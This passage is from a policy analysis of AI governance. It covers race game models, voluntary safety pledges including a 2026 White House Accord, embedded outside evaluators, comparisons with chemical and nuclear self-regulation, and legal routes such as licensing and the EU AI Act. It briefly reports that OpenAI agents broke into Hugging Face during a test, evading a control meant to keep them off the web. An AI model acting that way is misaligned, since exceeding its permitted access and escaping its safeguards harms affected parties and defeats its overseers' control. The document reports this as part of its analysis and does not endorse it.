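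The usual models assume that each state would restrain itself a little on its own, and that each further unit of restraint costs more than the last, by an amount that stays the same or grows. Karp and Simon prove that a stable agreement then has at most three members if benefits rise in proportion to restraint. If the increases in cost shrink with each unit instead, an agreement of any size can be stable. A state that joins bears the cost of matching the existing members, but its entry also leads all of them to do more. When further units of restraint cost little more than earlier ones, that response can be large enough to make joining worthwhile. In Karp and Simon's example, a small group of countries replaces coal with gas, and one more member can lead the whole group to switch to solar power.

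They admit that small differences in the numbers can determine whether a large agreement is stable. They also report that laboratory experiments moderately support the prediction that participation will be low in the simplest version of the game.

Nobody has measured the cost of restraint in AI well enough to know which case applies. The cost might level off as limits get stricter. For instance, once inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, checking a strict limit may cost little more than checking a loose one. But Karp and Simon also assume that countries are identical, so their reply shows that many states might join, not that the leader would be one of them.

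### Depth against breadth

A body can attract more members by asking less of them. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states rarely break treaties because the treaties ask little of them, and that states avoid deeper cooperation because they can't or won't enforce it. They were answering Abram and Antonia Chayes, who thought that states comply mainly because of a norm of keeping promises and that penalties matter little. Barrett tested the Chayeses' view by assuming that every member complies. Where the cost of taking part doesn't depend on how many others do, this assumption didn't increase cooperation at all, because the norm doesn't oblige states to make promises in the first place.

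Deeper agreements can therefore attract fewer members. If all members must follow the same rule, the rule has to suit the most reluctant of them. Karp and Simon note from earlier studies that a shallow agreement may achieve more in total than a deep one, because enough extra states join to make up for the weaker terms. The New Delhi summit declaration attracted both leading states by being shallow, but it is doubtful that it achieved anything.

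Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that the trade-off between broad membership and strong obligations depends on the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If members can take on different levels of obligation, an agreement can admit a reluctant state without weakening anyone else's duties. An AI body could, for example, inspect states that host large data centres and require only incident reports from the rest.

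Giving some members lighter duties helps a body grow without weakening its existing members' commitments, but it does much less to bring in an actor that is ahead in AI. A light duty for Kenya would do little harm because Kenya trains no frontier models, but the same duty for the United States would exempt most of the world's AI compute from serious rules.

### Those who can go it alone

Barrett's outsiders do well because nobody can shut them out of the benefits. Many other international arrangements can exclude outsiders, and a state may join one even though it ends up worse off than before. Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the world*, used European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement to show how this happens. Some states had what he called "go-it-alone power", meaning that they would have gained from the new arrangement even if others had refused to take part.

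Suppose a small country gets a payoff of 5 from the world as it is. Two large neighbours then form a bloc, which would leave the country with 2 if it stays outside and 3 if it joins. It joins, but is still worse off than before. The participation constraint holds because it compares joining only with staying outside, not with the old arrangement, which is no longer available. Gruber therefore stresses that voluntary membership is poor evidence that an institution benefits all its members. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised this account of why states join, but disputed Gruber's explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

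In a later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, Gruber (2004) writes that such bodies are shaped by participants that can remove the status quo as an option and by those least unhappy with it. In AI, the United States fits both descriptions. It can build a club such as Pax Silica, which partners hesitate to stay out of for fear of losing access to American models, and it still has most of the world's AI compute if no agreement is reached.

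Two leading states acting together would have even more of this power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) considers a scheme in which members would trade AI products only with states that an international organisation had certified. According to the paper, other countries would have a powerful incentive to sign if the United States and China adopted something similar.

Go-it-alone power works when members can keep the benefits to themselves, as they can with chips, markets and access to models, but they can't keep a lower risk of catastrophe to themselves. If the United States restrained its developers alone, China would be safer too and would have no need to join. Smaller states also can't easily use this power against the leader. Trade penalties might make it more expensive for the United States to stay out, but states with so little of the world's AI compute can't take away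 the status quo it prefers.

### What a leader gives up and what it may get

A leading state or developer that joins a serious agreement may lose some of its lead and have to reveal secrets to inspectors. It also gives up freedom of action, such as the right to deploy a new model in a military crisis. In return, it may get restraint from its rivals, a lower risk of accidents and rules that suit its products. Recent formal models of AI races give these losses and gains different weights, and their conclusions about the leader differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how restraint affects its lead.

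The simplest of them leaves the lead out. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two equal countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each can develop it at a normal pace or accelerate. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*. If one accelerates alone, the cautious country's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss *c* from accidents, misuse or conflict. Racing is the best choice whatever the other does if

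(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 40, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The temptation to accelerate is then 0.2 × 60, or 12. If the shared loss is below 12, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates, although both would prefer mutual caution. If the loss is above 12, mutual caution is stable, but so is a mutual race. A country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, because it will suffer the loss anyway.

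Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the second case a trust dilemma, and argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it describes the real race. On their account, if superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, racing to build it risks war between great powers and loss of control of the systems. The prospect of that power, which is the usual reason for racing, is then also a reason to stop, provided that each side trusts the other to stop too. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a series of AGI race games could create conditions for cooperation.

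*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, and finds that a lead makes a state more willing to stop. Each state either pauses or races, and a state that wins the race has a 15% chance of losing control. Four situations can follow: both pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

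Suppose the frontrunner has an 80% chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels that Roussel and colleagues illustrate. Under their formulas, the frontrunner accepts a mutual pause once the harm from losing control reaches about 4% of the value of a safe victory. The laggard accepts only when the harm reaches about 3.1 times that value. The frontrunner will probably win anyway, so racing mostly adds danger. The laggard has to take risks to have a chance of winning.

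This result is encouraging only if a real pause would slow everyone down and preserve the frontrunner's lead, as it does in the model, where the frontrunner keeps its 80% chance of winning when both sides pause. It doesn't apply to the kind of pause an American official has in mind if they expect China to use it to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse a situation closer to the one that official feared. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady speed. When the stronger company's models get too far ahead of safety research, both companies face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. In the cooperative strategy, the leader gives up its lead for safety by pausing until the follower catches up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research.

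Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome at low risk. At high risk, cooperation is stable and an unconditional race is not. At intermediate risk, either can happen, and the leader's decision depends on how it expects the follower to act after catching up. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down and then meets a rival who keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. Even this 1.5% difference is enough for the leader to refuse. If safety research is already far behind, the leader races forever because it would lose too much by waiting, so the company that most needs to stop may be the least willing to do so.

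Secrecy makes cooperation harder. When developers delay revealing new models, a company that breaks an agreement can build a larger lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, companies can sustain restraint only if that delay is short enough. A leader that insists on keeping its internal models secret therefore weakens its own reason to join, because its rivals will want the same secrecy.

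### The price of checking

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two states that consider pausing together for 36 months. Each values the pause at 2.5 and an open race at 1, so neither will join if the burden of monitoring exceeds 1.5. A 32% chance of discovering a secret programme in time is enough to deter it, because discovery would lead the other state to restart its own.

The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader's advances and has less left to learn from them as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later would catch up faster. After 24 months of compliance, it would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors must then work faster, and the cost of monitoring rises from 0.86 at the start to 1.80. It passes the limit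 of 1.5 after 18.9 months, when both states would do better without the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it means that the agreement can't begin.

As in Roussel and colleagues' work, the weaker state is harder to satisfy. If the leader could expect 60% of the control over AI after an open race, rather than 50%, the agreement would last only 2.9 months. This is because the agreement fixes each side's share, and the follower gains less from protecting a smaller share.

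Gan's model includes only the financial cost of monitoring. Inspections can also expose a state's secrets, and arms-control scholars whom Gan cites think this is one reason such agreements are rare. A leader has more secrets worth stealing, so the model probably overstates a leader's willingness to join.

| Model | Players | The lead under mutual restraint | Other important assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
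| Abraham and colleagues | Two equal countries | Neither starts ahead | One country certainly builds AGI; both see the same risks and rewards |
| Roussel and colleagues | Leading and lagging states | The leader keeps its chance of winning | Each state decides once; the race ends when one wins |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two companies | The follower catches up | Development costs nothing; neither company can speed up safety research |
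| Gan | Leading and following states | The gap stays fixed, but the time needed to close it shrinks | Payoffs are illustrative; inspectors never raise a false alarm |

These models show which beliefs would make it reasonable for an actor that is ahead to refuse to join. They do not predict what Washington or Beijing will do, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of some values in the game.

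### When the balance tips

A leader has reason to join if it expects the reduced danger and its rivals' restraint to be worth more than the position, secrets and freedom it would lose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns chips that could enforce an agreement's rules, concludes that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the AI race could benefit from joining. If it wouldn't benefit, the state behind it could offer concessions. Developers may also see advantages in common rules. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing frontier development, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon supported the idea. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front, which would give those companies a reason to join.

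The leading actor's view of the danger matters most. Gan's main example assumes that governments think an open race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. In a separate calculation, which uses risks from a simulated race, an agreement lasts about three days at the original monitoring cost if full-speed development has a 25% chance of causing catastrophe. A government that puts the risk at 5% and its lead at a year or more could refuse without reasoning badly, so its critics would have to dispute its estimate of the risk.

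Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions are already moving towards restraint. They cite opinion polls, the Bletchley declaration, the Biden administration's order on AI safety, and the new government safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the US government turned against the Paris statement and the UN panel. The alarm over AI hacking in 2026 supports their case better, but the US–Chinese talks that followed have set no limits on developers.

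A shrinking lead might also make the leader more willing to join. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the incentives to sign may depend sensitively on how far ahead the leading state is. A state that expects its rival to catch up has less to protect by staying out, and more reason to settle the rules while it can still shape them. But states that are nearly level are harder to police. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. By the time a leader is willing to sign, verifying the agreement may require too much monitoring to be practical.

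## What have voluntary commitments got developers to do?

Like states, companies sign only what leaves them no worse off, yet the leading American developers have signed several sets of voluntary safety commitments since 2023. These are public pledges that no law required, and a company can usually withdraw one as freely as it made it. So far the pledges seem to have got developers to publish more and, lately, to give some outsiders access, but there is much less evidence that they have made any developer hold back a model.

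### Eight promises, then a threshold

Seven American companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies had signed the pledge by July 2024. The signatories agreed to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangers before release, but only models more powerful than those already on the market. They also agreed to share what they learned about risks and to protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which let anyone who copies them run the model. Three other commitments were to invite reports of security flaws, to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and to publish each model's abilities and limits. The last two were to research social risks and to apply AI to problems such as disease, which many of the companies were already doing.

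Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. This time the companies had a deadline. Each was to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 defining how much risk of severe harm would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that threshold.

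In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks out of the twenty that had signed the commitments. Each company chose its own threshold and can change it. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that one company's pause would achieve little while others carried on. The race models would predict both changes from a company whose rivals keep racing.

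### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine sets out:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
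2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch but did not sign the Accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges and are among the five largest owners of AI compute. No Chinese developer took part either, so the Accord covers a narrower group than the one that signed in Seoul.

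The accord leaves most of the difficult decisions to the companies. Mondaq's legal analysis, *Trump's AI Accord*, notes that the accord creates no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the task force he set up to follow it through has no statutory authority. There is no common auditor or testing method. Each company's reports go to its own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them.

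Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then certify them. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules about who may conduct them, but she is right that the Accord lacks these definitions.

The commitments originally had no dates, but on 3 December the six companies agreed some with the task force, as listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about boards is softer, as the companies only "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January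 to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

Much of this was not new to the signatories. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that they were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, makes the same point about internal controls and adds that they do not always work, as when the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The external audit therefore seems the deepest commitment, since it is the one that could reveal whether a company's existing controls work.

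### Keeping score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 pledge on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric for the eight commitments. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

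Other scorecards cover more than a single pledge. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, had eight experts grade eight developers on 35 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including all three Chinese companies, got grades in the D range. No developer scored above a D on plans for controlling AI that surpasses human ability. The average score in Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* was about 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 the year before, although the indicators had changed. IBM, which trains no models near the frontier, came top with 95.

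These scores measure what companies disclose, which may be better or worse than what they do. A company that scores zero for weight security may have left its servers unprotected, or it may have sensibly kept its security measures secret. Full marks for testing may mean only that the company described its tests well. OpenAI scored highest on the White House pledge in 2025, but in July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

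A high score also doesn't show that the pledge caused anything. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would publish such accounts. To measure a pledge's effect, researchers would have to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, and there are too few frontier developers for that. Scoring does embarrass companies that have promised a document and not produced it. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians from both houses accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full details of its safety tests. They could make this accusation only because Google had made the commitments. Google denied breaking them.

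### What outsiders get to see

Access for outside evaluators has changed more than anything else. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, tested GPT-4 in 2023 without access to the final version. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with developers as informal pilots. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff for a review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined a report Anthropic issued in February 2026, also drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

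METR staff and a colleague then investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They were at first given two days on OpenAI's premises, and eventually had six. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose work was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In September, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too.

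Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started work. OpenAI announced four evaluators in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the Accord. The terms differ a good deal. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describe METR's terms at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the others.

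| Evaluator and company | Size or length | What the evaluator sees | What the company can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
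| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Only Anthropic's arrangement matches what the two chief executives promised. Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that nobody could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

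Mother Jones goes too far in objecting that OpenAI approves the evaluators' staff, since any company would want to screen strangers before showing them unreleased models. Apollo and Transluce are also allowed to tell the public when restrictions affected their conclusions, which makes it harder for OpenAI to use those restrictions quietly. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious problem. Developers often use their strongest models in-house well before releasing them, and the public would learn nothing from Transluce about those models. The complete findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

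Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, other employees may now be less willing to talk to evaluators.

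Auditors' funding is another weak point, because a company that pays its auditor can replace it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot beyond computing costs and workspace, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Evaluators that can run on donations are easier to trust, but only a few nonprofits do this work and six companies need auditors by the end of December, so some of the auditors will probably be commercial firms that depend on their clients.

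Developers also give the US government access to their models. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the Commerce Department's testing centre test their models before and after release. The centre began in 2023 as the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026). An executive order of June 2026 then created a wider voluntary scheme. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that an earlier draft would have given the government access to models 90 days before release, and that the administration cut this to 30. Goryachev lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants in the framework that followed in August.

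Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the order but told CGTN (2026) that the government needed the power to block dangerous releases. The government's hold-up of Claude Fable 5 suggests that it already has some informal power to do so. A company that sells to the government and depends on its goodwill may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new abilities. Members can warn each other this way faster than any regulator could. But each member decides what to share, and outsiders cannot tell what it has withheld.

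### Why sign?

Companies have at least one selfish reason to sign a pledge: it may prevent a law. Suppose a law would cost a developer 10 and has an even chance of passing, for an expected cost of 5. A pledge that costs 3 to keep and cuts the chance to 10% lowers the expected total to 4, so the company signs. A nearly empty pledge that costs 0.5 and cuts the chance only to 40% lowers it to 4.5, which is still better than signing no pledge. How much a company offers depends on how hard lawmakers are to satisfy, and the company loses this reason to keep its pledge if the threat of a law disappears.

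*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) found that the threat of regulation led companies to cut toxic emissions before stricter laws passed. Companies cut emissions more in American states with more members of environmental groups, where stricter laws were more likely.

The Accord seems to have begun in the same way. Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson discussed concerns about AI regulation while sitting next to each other at the state dinner for Xi Jinping, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then drafted the principles and circulated them to other executives. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, which counts against the most cynical reading, though this wording doesn't commit them to anything. They agreed on their first deadlines a month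 after the party keener on AI regulation won both houses of Congress, but that timing is suggestive at most.

Voluntary commitments are also meant to reassure people. The White House meeting was a response to public fear of AI, and Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the audits should give people more confidence in the technology (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Business customers have a more concrete interest, because they are connecting AI agents to their own systems. A pledge reassures them only if they can tell a careful signatory from a careless one, but two companies could meet the Accord's audit requirement with audits of very different quality.

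A cautious company may also want to bind its rivals. Testing takes time, and a developer that tests for a month is less likely to lose customers if everyone else does the same. Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators prompted Altman to follow within days, but OpenAI then delivered less than Anthropic and faced no penalty beyond bad press. A pledge without penalties binds the rivals that care about their reputation for safety, who are probably not the ones a cautious company worries about most.

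### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried self-regulation for much longer. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies worldwide. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. In its early years the programme did not require outside inspections or set explicit penalties.

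*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other American chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more for their size and line of business were more likely to belong. After the programme began, members cleaned up no faster than non-members, and probably more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want the good reputation it brings without doing the work.

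Later research found more mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside, but their companion study found that it cut accidents by more than two thirds. A plausible explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI developers behave the same way, they will be most reliable where their own property is at stake. The low scores for protecting model weights may then be the most misleading in the White House study, since developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights.

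American nuclear operators did better. Within a year of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends teams that include engineers from rival utilities to inspect each plant, and grades the results. Its president has presented the grades to the assembled chief executives in private, so that those with bad plants have to face their peers. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Emergency shutdowns fell steeply over the following two decades, though the government was also tightening its rules during that time.

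In *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of the institute, Rees (1994) argues that it needed the government's backing. The institute's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

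| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | None compulsory | Regular inspection by peers | An auditor that each company chooses |
| Cost of a bad result | None specified | Higher premiums, shame before peers, a regulator's attention | None specified |
| Regulator able to shut members down | No single one | Yes | No |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, as most were local monopolies | Very strong |

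The Accord has more outside checking than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had early on, but otherwise it resembles that programme more than the nuclear one. Competition between developers matters as much as the lack of a regulator. An AI developer could lose its lead by showing a rival how it works, whereas a nuclear utility lost no customers by showing another how it ran its control room. The nuclear operators were also convinced that another accident at any plant could close all the plants. AI companies might come to believe something similar after a bad enough incident, but the break-ins of summer 2026 did not stop customers from using their models.

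### A first draft of the law?

Defenders of voluntary pledges point to their speed. The Accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week. Pledges are also easier to revise than statutes, and Mondaq notes that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete. Pledges can also give lawmakers a starting point, as when the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became the model for duties in California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. Some developers had already shown that the practice was workable, which made it harder for others to call it impossible.

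Critics answer that developers have had enough time. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks. CNBC reports that others compare the present arrangement to letting the biggest banks guard against a financial crisis. Pledges can also weaken a later law, because companies that write the first draft choose what it covers. Amodei had called for slower development earlier in September, but the Accord that Zuckerberg drafted covers controls, audits and boards, and none of its four layers concerns speed.

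The record supports defenders of voluntary commitments only if a law follows. Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators see things no outsider saw in 2023, without any law requiring it. But each company can end this access whenever it likes, and it is most likely to want to when the evaluators find something that would cost it money.

### When a broken promise is a deceptive one

A voluntary pledge can have legal force even if no AI law exists. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and many states have similar laws. To prove deception, the commission has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It has pursued many companies for breaking privacy promises they were free not to make. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in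 2019 for violating it. The fine depended on the order, because the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for breaching an order or rule that already applies to it.

An AI developer would be making a false statement of fact if it told customers that an independent auditor checks its controls when it had hired none. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to disprove, and a company that says it "will aim" to hold a board meeting has not deceived anyone if it tried to hold one. The Federal Trade Commission would not have to prove that anyone relied on a promise, but it would have to show that the promise was likely to matter to consumers. That is easier to show for a promise on a product page than for one in a document signed at the White House. Investors could bring similar claims against a listed company that misled them about its safety practices.

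The December and January deadlines should therefore be easier to enforce than the Accord. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, knows the method well because Trump made him chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. But this kind of enforcement punishes only companies that promised something definite, so it doesn't affect developers that made no promise, and it gives the others a reason to keep their next pledge vague.

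## What can the law make developers do?

Only a legislature can bind a developer that has made no promise for a consumer-protection agency to enforce. As of December 2026, the EU, China and California have laws in force that bind frontier developers, and New York and Illinois have passed laws whose main duties begin in 2027 and 2028. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.

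### Four legal routes

The least intrusive laws make developers disclose information. A developer may have to publish its plan for managing severe risks, report accidents by a deadline and leave employees free to report dangers, but it still decides what to build and when to release it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, defends this approach. It argues that a first law should produce the evidence that later ones need, because lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. Companies design the safeguards because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims.

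A licence goes further, because the developer has to wait for an official's approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could introduce licensing in steps. Developers would first notify a regulator of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment before starting it, and eventually need approval, as companies already do for rocket launches. After seeing independent test results, the regulator could also decide whether to allow release. An agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and a check at release comes too late to prevent that. Approval before training comes early enough, but it requires the regulator to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

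In May 2026, the Trump administration considered requiring developers to get clearance before release. Its economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the review of new medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The order Trump signed in June made the scheme voluntary.

Governments can also set conditions for selling in their territory, wherever the seller is based. A company will meet the conditions if the market is worth more to it than the cost of complying, which is the participation constraint again. Governments with large markets therefore have more leverage. Few developers would give up selling in California, New York and Illinois to avoid writing a safety plan, for example. The three states have about 20% of the American population, but lawmakers there estimate that they make up about 40% of the country's AI market, according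 to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

A safe harbour instead rewards developers that submit to an approved independent verifier by giving them some protection in court if their models later cause harm. Since 2018, Ohio has let companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard use that as a defence when customers sue over a data breach. An early version of a California bill, SB 813, would have given certified AI developers a similar advantage in lawsuits over injury and property damage.

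A safe harbour is worth only as much to a developer as the liability it removes. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it 8 a year, and verification would cost 3 a year and halve its lawsuit costs. Its total would fall from 8 to 7, so it would sign up. If courts seldom hold developers responsible and the expected cost of lawsuits is only 2, the developer would not pay 3 even for complete immunity. A legislature that wants companies to seek verification may therefore have to make them liable first.

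A verifier that the developer chooses and pays is open to the same pressure as the Accord's auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license competing verifiers and revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that competition would let testing methods improve faster than a statute could. But competition could also reward leniency, so much depends on whether officials would actually revoke licences. California took a simpler approach in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 as signed creates a framework for independent audits, and that a companion law sets up a state register of auditors and standards for their independence.

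### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most developed law that regulates frontier developers by setting conditions for market access. It applies to anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU, and providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Every provider has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, protect them against theft, reduce large-scale risks such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

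These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a later package of amendments, postponed the separate rules on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

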